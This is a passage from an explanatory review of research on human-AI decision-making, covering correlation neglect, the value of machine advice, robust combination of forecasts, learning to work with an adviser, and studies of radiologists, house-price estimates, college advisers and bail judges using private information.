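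When the machine's precision is 1, the marginal value of its advice is 0.045 and the penalty is 0.027, so correlation neglect loses about 60% of the possible gain. It also makes the person overconfident, since they expect a loss of 0.333 but incur one of 0.482. A weak machine does modest harm in this example, raising the expected loss by at most about 2%, when its precision is near 0.3. The harm was far greater in the disease example because the double-counted flag pushed the doctor over the threshold for treatment.

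In this example, synergy disappears once overlap reaches 0.75. With a lower overlap of 0.45, advice never harms the person, and synergy lasts until the machine's precision reaches about 1.55. With a higher overlap of 0.85, the person alone does best while the machine's precision is below 1, and the machine alone does best above that. At this higher overlap, a person who neglects the overlap does worse with the advice than without it at every precision the model allows.

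### How well do the assumptions hold?

Amin and colleagues' model is about estimating a number, but many real decisions are yes or no. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, covers that case. When both answers are equally likely at the outset, harm still requires an overlap above one half, but the thresholds move. At an overlap of 0.67, assistance harms a person with correlation neglect when the machine's capability is below 0.34 times their own, and synergy lasts until it is 1.31 times their own. The range for synergy is wider than in the estimation model because only the direction of the evidence matters, so overconfidence alone does not change the answer. When one answer is more likely at the outset, overconfidence can lead the person to wrongly override the prior, and the range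 for synergy shrinks.

Both versions assume that evidence follows a bell curve. Kong and colleagues argue that this is a fair approximation when many small cues add up, and a poorer one when cues are few or extreme cues are common. The approximation may therefore be poor when a single old entry reveals lupus. In the bell-curve model with squared error, advice is also always worth less to someone who already has information than to someone who has none. The model therefore rules out the pattern in the disease example and can miss cases where two weak signals are useful only together.

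#### Do people really neglect overlap?

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people double-count repeated information. On their scale, 0 means allowing fully for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people in the main version of the task, 0.65 with higher stakes, and 0.00 in a simpler version. This suggests that people can allow for shared evidence when its structure is easy to see, and that a stronger incentive does not help much when the structure is hard to see.

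People also make mistakes other than correlation neglect. Hossain and Okui (2019) found in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that radiologists in an earlier experiment neglected the overlap and also gave the machine too little weight.

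Kong and colleagues looked for both mistakes in ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. The models were GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and the questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

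The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so the model correctly predicts that advice would help. The workers' main mistake was giving the machine's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues rejected complete neglect of the overlap but could not measure how much of it workers allowed for. One method suggested about a third, and another suggested all of it. With so little overlap, people who ignore it and people who allow for it give nearly the same answers, so this dataset is a weak test of correlation neglect.

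Giving advice too little weight can protect people who neglect overlap. In the yes/no version, a person who gives the machine half the proper weight is harmed only if overlap exceeds 0.75. At an overlap of 0.67, halving the weight removes the harm from weak machines, but the machine alone then outperforms the pair once it is 1.22 times as capable as the person, instead of 1.31 times.

The person in these models never learns. In practice, someone who saw the outcomes would find their errors larger than expected and might begin to discount the advice. But they would have to work out whether the errors came from the machine, their own judgement or evidence that both had used. Amin and colleagues leave repeated interaction to future work.

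#### Does overlap stay the same as machines improve?

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field. Suppose a machine has access to 1,000 cues and the person knows 400 of them. If a weak machine picks up 100 cues at random, the person will already know about 40 of them. If a strong machine picks up 800, the person will know about 320. The overlap is about 40% of the machine's cues in both cases. It would change if machines gained access to new kinds of data, such as readings from a new sensor, or if people began to look at different evidence.

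ChatBench gives this argument mixed support. Estimated overlap varied by subject, as expected if it depends on the field, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and almost zero in moral reasoning. But it also differed between the two language models, which would not be expected under random sampling from the same pool. The estimates are also sensitive to the method. A second method, which used workers' stated confidence, put overlap at 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, much higher than the first method did, and ranked the two models in the opposite order.

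A stable overlap matters for Amin and colleagues' conclusion that machines will eventually do better alone than with people who neglect overlap. Their formula supports this only if the machine's precision can rise far enough, and the information in its sources limits that precision. Suppose that everything the machine could ever read has a total precision of 1, and that a doctor with the same precision gets two thirds of it from those sources and one third from examining the patient. A machine that had learned everything in its sources would still be below the threshold of 1.10 from the earlier example, and the doctor would do better with its advice than either would alone. Private information can therefore preserve synergy indefinitely, even when the person uses the advice badly.

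### Why a better score need not make a better adviser

Benchmarks usually measure the machine alone, but an adviser's usefulness depends on how much it improves the person's decisions. Suppose the person from the earlier example, with p and h equal to 1, can consult one of two machines. The first has a precision of 1 and an overlap of 0.67, and the second has a precision of 0.5 and no overlap. The first is better alone, with an expected loss of 0.500 compared with 0.667. But the second reduces an ideal person's loss by 0.100, more than twice the first's reduction of 0.045. The second's advantage is even larger for someone with correlation neglect, because it gives them nothing to double-count. This is why Amin and colleagues suggest training machines to predict what people miss.

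Which adviser is better can also depend on the decision. A program that misses few ill patients but raises many false alarms may be the better choice when treatment is harmless and the worse one when it is dangerous. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains this with David Blackwell's criterion, under which one source of information is better than another only if it supports decisions that are at least as good, however harmful each kind of mistake is. When neither source meets this standard, no single ranking of the two holds for every use.

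Guo and colleagues tested whether marginal value predicts which of two equally accurate machines will help people more. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a machine's estimate. People saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, so people could make little use of them. One machine used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%. In the best case, the first machine could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best achievable from people's own guesses, and the second by 2.0.

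The machine with more new information reduced people's average error slightly more than the other machine did, by 6.2 points compared with 6.0. This advantage came almost entirely from one group, whose display highlighted the features that gave the machine information people lacked. In that group, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply that the order was reversed among people who saw an ordinary explanation or none, with reductions of about 5.9 and 6.3 points. A higher marginal value seems to have helped only when people could see where the new information was.

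Both machines also helped people by more than their marginal value. The second could reduce error by at most 2.0 points for someone who already made ideal use of their own judgement, yet it reduced people's actual error by three times as much. Most of its benefit must have come from correcting errors that people could, in principle, have avoided with what they already knew. A machine with little new information can therefore still help people who make poor use of what they already know.

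## Can a person gain from advice whose quality they do not know?

Often nobody yet knows how accurate a machine's advice is. A scientist choosing which experiments to run can ask a language model to predict hundreds of results and compare its predictions with their own in an afternoon, but they have to run the experiments to find out which predictions are right. Byun and Wilder study this situation, in which the person knows how the machine's forecasts relate to their own but not how closely the machine's forecasts track the truth.

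### A rule that is guaranteed to help

Suppose the state is a number, such as the size of an experiment's effect, measured from its average value. The person's forecast is the best estimate they can make from what they know, and the loss is squared error. The *covariance* between the machine's forecast and the truth measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. The person does not know its value but considers a range of values possible. A rule for combining the two forecasts is guaranteed to help if its expected loss is no higher than the person's own for every value in that range, and lower for at least one.

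The simplest candidate adds a small fraction, b, of the machine's forecast to the person's own. If the person's *shortfall* is the truth minus their forecast, this changes the expected loss by

b² × (variance of the machine's forecast) − 2b × (covariance of the machine's forecast with the shortfall).

When b is small, the first term hardly matters, and the rule helps as long as the machine's forecast tends to be high when the person's is too low.

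A machine that tracks the truth can help because its forecasts are high when the truth is high, and a cautious person's forecast tends to be too low then. Shared errors reduce this benefit. If the same misleading report raised both forecasts, the machine's is high when the person's is too high. This harm disappears if the errors are uncorrelated and becomes an advantage if they are negatively correlated. In either case, the person needs only to be sure that the machine's covariance with the truth is above some positive minimum. A weight on the machine's advice that is safe at that minimum is also safe if the machine turns out to be better.

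Positively correlated errors leave less room. Byun and Wilder prove that a positive weight on the machine's forecast is guaranteed to help only if

covariance of the errors < minimum covariance of the machine's forecast with the truth × noise share,

where the noise share is the fraction of the variance in the person's signal that is noise. With a minimum covariance of 0.3 and a noise share of 0.4, the limit is 0.12. If the covariance of the errors could be 0.12 or more, no positive weight is safe.

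When the error covariance is below the limit, the best guaranteed gain from a rule of this form is the squared distance between the two, divided by the variance of the machine's forecast. Suppose that this variance and the variance of the truth are both 1, so that the person's own expected loss is 0.4. If the errors are uncorrelated, the guaranteed gain is 0.12² = 0.0144, or 3.6% of the loss. An error covariance of 0.05 reduces the gain to about 1.2% of the loss, and one of −0.1 raises it to about 12%. A machine that is better than the person's worst case will help more than these minimums.

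The limit on shared error rises with the noise share, so it is higher for people with poor information. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, a cautious rule of this kind improved on the person's own forecasts only when the person's signal was noisier than the machine's. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, because the main reason to use the machine is then that the person's own information is poor.

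Their proof also implies an equivalent test that is easier to apply: the machine's minimum covariance with the truth must be higher than the covariance between the two forecasts. The person can measure the covariance between the forecasts without running an experiment, but the machine's minimum covariance with the truth is an assumption that comparing forecasts cannot confirm. Suppose the two forecasts have a covariance of 0.35, and the machine's covariance with the truth could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Adding part of the machine's forecast does harm if its covariance with the truth is 0.3, and subtracting part of it does harm if that covariance is 0.5. No rule is therefore guaranteed to help, although someone who knew the exact value could gain from the advice at any value except 0.35.

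The same limit applies to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund an experiment. The safe rule is to change one's decision only when the machine's forecast would justify the change at every quality in the range.

### How similar are the errors of people and language models?

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and model errors in two datasets. In the first, people made 7,383 forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and GPT-5 answered the same questions. In the second, people and GPT-5-mini predicted effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. The errors were positively correlated in both datasets, so the researchers tried prompts meant to make the models err differently from people.

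| Prompt | Error correlation, future events | Error correlation, survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for a forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the likely human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |

Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset turned a positive correlation into a negative one. Its prompt told the model to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. This raised the model's own squared error on the survey experiments from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining its forecasts with the human ones gave a slightly lower error, 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 under the ordinary prompt and 0.0052 for the best use of the human forecasts alone. On future events, no prompt lowered the combined error by more than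 0.001.

A less accurate forecast can still improve a more accurate one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that the system was less accurate than market prices on heavily traded prediction markets, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

The correlation of 0.963 is less reliable than it looks. The human forecasts behind it had an average squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every question would give 0.25. On ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports 0.111 for the median forecast of leading human forecasters and 0.145 for the general public's. Individual forecasts are usually worse than the median, but a gap this large suggests that some forecasts were matched to the wrong outcomes. Such mismatches would distort the human and model errors in the same way, making the errors look more alike.

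Error correlations on yes-or-no questions also tend to be high simply because both errors include the same outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older language models on 568 such questions. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The correlation can also be high between two forecasters who are *calibrated*, meaning that events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If half the answers are yes, each forecaster has an average squared error of 0.15, and their evidence is independent given the outcome, their errors still have a correlation of 0.6. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found between human forecasters,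 but that comparison may mix different kinds of question.

There is better evidence that language models resemble one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which models to combine for the most accurate forecasts. Many leading models made such similar predictions that adding another helped little. The best combinations included accurate models that differed from the rest, such as Grok 4. A person who is unsure about one model's advice may therefore learn little by asking a second.

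*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other subjects. The participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the participants were right and the model was wrong. This share would have been about 15% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so people and the model tended to get the same questions wrong.

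Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the model had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Xu and colleagues adjusted the stated confidence of both to match their past accuracy, then used it to choose between their answers, but reached only 69.3%. The model's confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to when people should take over.

### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

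Even perfectly calibrated confidence would not solve this problem. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which a person and a machine each give a calibrated probability. A fixed rule turns these into an answer, for instance by averaging them or by following whichever side is more confident. They prove that if a rule is never less accurate than the worse of the two, in any situation, it must always follow the person or always follow the machine, except when the other is completely certain.

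A small example, built like their proof, shows how averaging can fail. A doctor and a program assess 24 patients, and treatment is right for anyone more likely than not to be ill.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Program's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 healthy | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 4 ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 14 ill | 100% | 70% | 85% |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. Of the 10 patients the doctor gives a 40% chance of illness, 4 are ill, and of the 20 the program gives a 70% chance, 14 are ill. Averaging their probabilities leads to treating everyone, which is right for 18 patients. The program alone would also be right for 18, and the doctor alone for 20. If we add a second group of 24 patients with the doctor's and the program's probabilities swapped, each alone is right for 38 of the 48 patients, but averaging is right for only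 36. Following whichever is more confident is also right for 36.

Someone with records of past cases could do far better, getting all 48 right by noticing that the patient was healthy whenever neither side was certain. Calibration describes how accurate each side is on its own. The records also show how cases tend to turn out when the doctor's estimate is 40% and the program's is 70%, which cannot be learned from either side's track record alone.

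The exception for certainty suggests a safe way to divide the work, in which one side decides and the other overrides only when it cannot be wrong. If the doctor decided and the program overrode only when certain, they would be right for 42 of the 48 patients. But 95% confidence is not enough for the guarantee, and few real judgements are certain.

The theorem also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. Under squared error, the average of two probability forecasts is never worse than the worse of the two, but this does not guarantee that averaging helps a person who is already better than the machine. Byun and Wilder require an improvement on the person's own forecast, so their stricter condition still applies.

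#### What should a cautious person do?

When the relationship between two sources is unknown, it can be best to ignore one of them. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a treatment worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. The two diseases are equally common. Coughing affects 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while fever affects 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. No study has recorded both symptoms in the same patients.

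Treating everyone with a cough yields 8.5 per patient on average. A doctor who assumed that the symptoms were independent within each disease would treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. That rule would yield 8.75 if the assumption were correct, but only 7.5 under the least favourable relationship between the symptoms. de Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, using only the best source gives the highest guaranteed payoff.

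In more complicated decisions, a person can gain from using both sources. Suppose there is also a flu treatment with the corresponding benefits and harms. Relying on one symptom for both decisions guarantees 15, but using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. Similarly, a person who cannot tell how a machine's evidence relates to their own might consult the machine only on the parts of a decision where it is the better source.

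#### Do past cases solve the problem?

Data on how the two sides' answers relate to outcomes would remove the need for such caution, but private information limits what a computer system can learn from the data. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that send each case to either a person or a model. To choose well, the system has to predict where the person will be more accurate. If a doctor's advantage comes from noticing how a patient walks, and the records do not mention this, two patients can have identical records even though only one of them needs the doctor. More past cases would improve the system's average choice for such patients, but it still could not tell which of them need the doctor.

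Lessons from one topic may also fail in another. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining human and model forecasts on all but one topic, then tested it on the topic left out. For survey experiments on immigration attitudes, its squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted on the topic itself. For event questions about prices, it did better than the formula fitted on that topic, perhaps because it was fitted on more data.

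### Learning together

A person who uses the same machine for years can learn how to respond to it, while its designers adjust what it recommends. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, study how fast both sides can improve. In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of the action chosen. Their version has two players, and each round has five steps:

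1. The machine observes its own information about the case.
2. It makes a recommendation.
3. The person sees the recommendation and their own information.
4. The person chooses an action.
5. Both see the action and its reward.

Each round is a new case, unlike in a POMDP, where a person could track an adviser's reliability along with the state. The machine has N₁ possible *policies*, which are rules for turning its information into a recommendation. The person has N₂ policies for turning a recommendation and their own information into one of K actions. *Regret* is the total reward the two lose over T rounds compared with using the best pair of policies from the start.

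If both sides had the same information and knew each other's policies, they could keep expected regret at or below √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)). The number of policies appears only inside a logarithm because one outcome can give evidence about many policies. Suppose a program has 100 ways of classifying patients, and a doctor then decides whether to treat. If the program could predict the doctor's response to each classification, a patient's recovery after treatment would be evidence about every policy that would have led to treatment.

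Private information can prevent this inference because the doctor's response may depend on something the program cannot observe. *Opacity* here means that neither side knows the other's policies, and it can prevent the inference even when both have the same information. In the worst case, an outcome is evidence only about the policy in use, so the machine must try its policies one by one. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that either obstacle alone can force regret of at least a constant times √(TN₁), even with only two actions and a person who always responds in the same way.

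The difference matters most when there are many policies. If the person has one policy and the machine's set grows from 100 policies to 10,000, the logarithmic bound rises by a factor of about 1.4, while the square-root bound rises by a factor of 10. Under the square-root bound, reaching the same average loss per case then takes 100 times as many cases.

An algorithm in which the person tells the machine which policy to use each round comes close to this limit, with regret of at most √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)). The person can learn efficiently about their own policies but must try the machine's separately. Developers do something similar when they use past data to pick a few versions of a system and then test each with its users. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that this is close to the best general approach when nothing more is known about the problem.

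#### What makes learning fast again?

Two assumptions together restore the logarithmic scaling. The first is that the machine has only a few possible recommendations, such as "treat" and "do not treat". The second, *policy space independence*, is that the difference in performance between any two machine policies is the same whichever policy the person uses. The person and the machine can then each improve without waiting for the other's policy to stop changing, and one outcome again tests every machine policy that would have given the same recommendation.

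The second assumption holds if a hospital decides in advance which cases the program handles and which go to a doctor. It also holds in most research on *learning to defer*, where a program learns when to pass a case to a person whose behaviour stays fixed. It can fail when a program recommends yes or no and a person gradually learns when to overrule it, which is a very common arrangement. Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture that learning is slow in this case too, but they have not proved it.

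These are worst-case results for players with unlimited reasoning power. Real people cannot carry out the calculations, but their problems may be easier than the worst case. For example, a doctor may know enough about how a program works to rule out most interpretations of its advice before seeing any outcomes.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) identifies another condition that speeds up learning. Suppose a person has 4 levels of confidence that the answer is yes, and the machine reports one of 10 levels. In general, the person must learn the right response to each of the 40 combinations. But if raising either confidence level while the other stays the same never makes a yes less probable, the person only needs to learn 4 thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, for how confident the machine must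 be before they should act. The bound on regret then no longer increases with the number of levels the machine uses.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on recorded judgements from two experiments, one about a card game and one with four classification tasks. The algorithms that searched for thresholds had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though the condition held only approximately. The exception was the task of guessing people's incomes from census data, where a yes often became less probable as the machine's confidence rose. The participants were not learning thresholds themselves, so the results do not show whether people would. The analysis also assumes that the correct answer always becomes known, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

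## Do people make good use of what they can see and the machine cannot?

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas in the 1950s, described a case in which people should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula ignores broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it may not contain one. A *broken-leg case* now means any case where a person knows a rare fact that should overturn a statistical prediction.

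People who can overrule a formula can act on these exceptions, but also on exceptions they only imagine. Suppose the formula predicts a trip to the cinema on each of 1,000 evenings and is right on 900 of them. On 10 of the 100 evenings it gets wrong, the professor stays home with a broken leg. A friend who spots all 10 and otherwise follows the formula is right on 910 evenings. If the friend also imagines an exception on 20 more evenings, perhaps because the professor looked tired, the professor will still go on about 18 of them. That leaves the friend right on about 894 evenings, fewer than the formula's 900.

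The harm done by an imagined exception depends on the formula's accuracy. If the formula is 90% accurate, overruling it for no good reason turns a right answer into a wrong one 90% of the time and a wrong answer into a right one 10% of the time. Five imagined exceptions therefore cancel out the benefit of four real ones. If the formula is only 60% accurate, five imagined exceptions cancel out the benefit of one real one. The more accurate the formula, the closer people must come to spotting one real exception for every one they imagine in order to break even.

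Meehl's example is easy because everyone knows that a broken leg is likely to keep someone from going out for the evening. Most private information is less decisive, so people also have to judge how far to depart from the machine's prediction.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed past cases from Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), a program's probability for each abnormality, both or neither. The program, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so only the radiologists could use the history. They knew this and had studied 50 examples of the program's output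 before they began.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case with the history available, and counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

The history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4%. The program's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the program's, so they were not ignoring it. Their assessments improved when the program gave an abnormality a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The predictions also improved the assessments of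 radiologists who were unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that an abnormality was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses *odds*, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log of final odds = b × (weight of the program's evidence) + d × (log of odds from the person's own information).

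An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that the program adds to what they already know. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a version of the model in which they gave the program's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b was less than d) and treated it as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, a form of correlation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 25% probability that an abnormality is present, and the program's prediction is four times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. If the two sources are independent, the probability should rise to 57%. But if both reflect the same shadow, the prediction might be only 1.2 times as likely given what the radiologist has already seen, and the probability should rise to just 29%. A radiologist who assumes independence and sets b to one half will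 reach 40% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

Correlation neglect can make the program's predictions harmful. Giving them too little weight cannot do so by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the predictions or to the program alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the predictions in many more cases.

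The specialists who set the standard had also read the history, so some of its benefit could come from radiologists and specialists relying on the same notes, even when the notes were misleading. The results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer, but all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

### House prices with missing features

Studies of house prices avoid this difficulty because the sale price is known. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people who had photographs of the houses used them to adjust the estimates of a model that did not have them. These people outperformed both the model and people working alone.

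Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether it helps to tell people what information a model lacks. They showed 664 people eight features of each house and a model's estimate of its price. The model lacked three of the features: the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Participants estimated the prices of 12 houses and learned the real price after each one, then estimated 12 more without feedback. One group was not told what the model lacked, another was told once at the start, and a third was told at the start and also saw a reminder beside every house.

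| Information about the missing features | Average reduction in error compared with the model alone |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and beside every house | $20,226 |

All three groups did better than the model, but neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy. Even people without prompts had learned to use the materials rating and the number of bathrooms. Among people with less experience of looking at homes for sale, the single prompt slightly increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have lowered their trust in the model without helping them correct its estimates. Repeated reminders made more experienced people's estimates easier to explain as a combination of the model's estimate and the features it lacked. Without the reminders, some of them had largely ignored the model.

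The type of heating could have caused correlation neglect. It predicts prices well on its own, but would have improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point because the model's other features already captured most of the same information. Only 4% of participants mentioned using it, but nearly all the practice houses had the same heating, which may have made it easy to dismiss.

These people clearly used information the model lacked, but no group worked without the model, so the experiment cannot establish synergy. The conditions were also favourable, with only eight features, all in a table, and immediate feedback during practice. Holstein and colleagues point out that people who screen calls about child abuse may have hundreds of pieces of information, and that some workers do not know which ones the model uses.

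### One weight for every case

People can know something useful and still fail to use it at the right time. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a habit called *naive advice weighting*, in which people take a weighted average of their own prediction and an algorithm's, using the same weights in every case, whether or not they know something the algorithm does not. As a result, they rely too much on the algorithm when their private information is valuable, and too little when it is not.

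Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units every week, and a shop manager always takes the midpoint between that forecast and her own. In an ordinary week she expects 120, settles on 110 and sells 100. Before a local festival that isn't in the algorithm's data, she correctly expects 200 but settles on 150. No fixed weight would be right for both weeks, because she should have followed the algorithm in the ordinary week and her own forecast in the festival week.

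Asking her a different question could help. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. The manager would ideally answer "zero" in the ordinary week and "add 100" before the festival. The paper proves that the second question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors, because mistakes they make in interpreting the algorithm's data no longer affect the result. Experiments with students and online workers support this. The advantage shrinks if people also make large random errors in using their private information, and the choice of question makes no difference for people who are perfectly consistent. The second question also wouldn't stop a manager from adding 100 units because she wrongly believes there will be a festival.

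### Looking for private knowledge in records

In ordinary work, researchers cannot give people private information or take it away as they can in an experiment. Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test that looks for signs of it in records of past decisions. It has three steps:

1. Find pairs of cases that have the same values on everything the algorithm uses.
2. Swap the two human decisions in each pair with a probability of one half, and repeat this many times to produce many altered versions of the records.
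3. Count how often an altered version fits the outcomes better than the real decisions do.

If doctors have no relevant information beyond the algorithm's inputs, swapping their decisions between two patients with the same inputs should not make the decisions fit the outcomes systematically worse. Suppose there are 10 such pairs in which a doctor admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two later suffered harm. If in at least nine pairs the doctor admitted the patient who suffered harm, that would be strong evidence that the doctor had extra information, since chance alone would produce such a result only about 1% of the time.

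A doctor can pass this test and still make worse decisions than the algorithm, for instance by noticing how ill a patient looks but misreading the laboratory results. A doctor may also fail the test despite having private knowledge, because a fact as rare as a broken leg may affect too few pairs for the test to detect.

#### College advisers

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this test to a programme at Georgia State University that combined a computer system for identifying students at risk with intensive advising. In a randomised trial, 520 students joined the programme and 517 had standard advising. Students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years and a significantly higher graduation rate after six. Of the 11 institutions in the trial, only Georgia State found significant benefits. The trial compared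 the whole programme with standard advising, so it does not show how much the advisers' own judgement contributed.

Advisers learned things that administrative records did not contain. One student told an adviser that a medical condition kept them from walking long distances, so the adviser helped plan a timetable with classrooms close together. The student got high grades that semester.

Schechtman and colleagues tested 20 types of action that advisers had recorded in 3,507 meetings with 424 students. Five types were associated with students' later grades or enrolment in ways that the matched characteristics did not explain. The researchers describe actions of these five types, about two thirds of all those recorded, as potentially guided by private knowledge.

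The association alone does not show that private knowledge led to better advice. Three of the five types of action, including advice about slow progress towards a degree, were associated with lower grades. Advisers may have noticed that these students were in trouble, or the advice may have harmed them. Recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term, but students who already plan to return may be more likely to ask for one. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on the algorithm's inputs, the person's actions and the outcomes cannot settle such questions without further assumptions. The advisers' notes provide some additional evidence, since advisers wrote that they considered students' finances, personal circumstances and career goals.

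The study also matched students mainly on information available when they enrolled, such as high school grades. An adviser who responded to a student's poor results last term could therefore appear to have private knowledge, although a program could use those results too. The system's original risk scores were unavailable, so the study could not identify when advisers departed from them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

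Georgia State could record students' grades whatever their advisers recommended, but in bail cases the judge's decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. The judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, often after seeing a risk score. If the judge detains the defendant, no one can observe whether they would have returned to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem* because the outcome, or label, is available only for some decisions.

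Suppose 100 defendants have the same low risk score. A judge releases 60 of them, and six miss their court date. The judge overrules the score and detains the other 40. The table compares two possible explanations.

| Reason for detaining the 40 | Released defendants who missed court | Detained defendants who would have missed court |
|---|---|---|
| The judge noticed real signs of risk | 6 of 60 | 16 of 40 |
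| The judge imagined signs of risk | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 |

The court's records would be identical in both cases because they do not include the last column.

If defendants are assigned to judges at random, a more lenient judge's decisions can help fill this gap. Suppose a second judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants. If 18 miss court, 40% of the 30 additional people released failed to appear, which suggests that the first judge detected real risk. If only nine miss court, the additional people were no riskier than the rest. This reasoning assumes that the second judge would release everyone the first judge would, or at least people with similar risks.

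*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses differences between judges to address this problem. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and the evidence suggests that they made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

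Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers does not work when all of them make the same choice. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child-abuse hotline where workers decide which calls to investigate. If workers never investigate a certain type of call, there are no outcomes for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training a model on workers' decisions where these appear consistent and on observed outcomes elsewhere. But workers may agree because they share useful knowledge or because they share a bias, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone.

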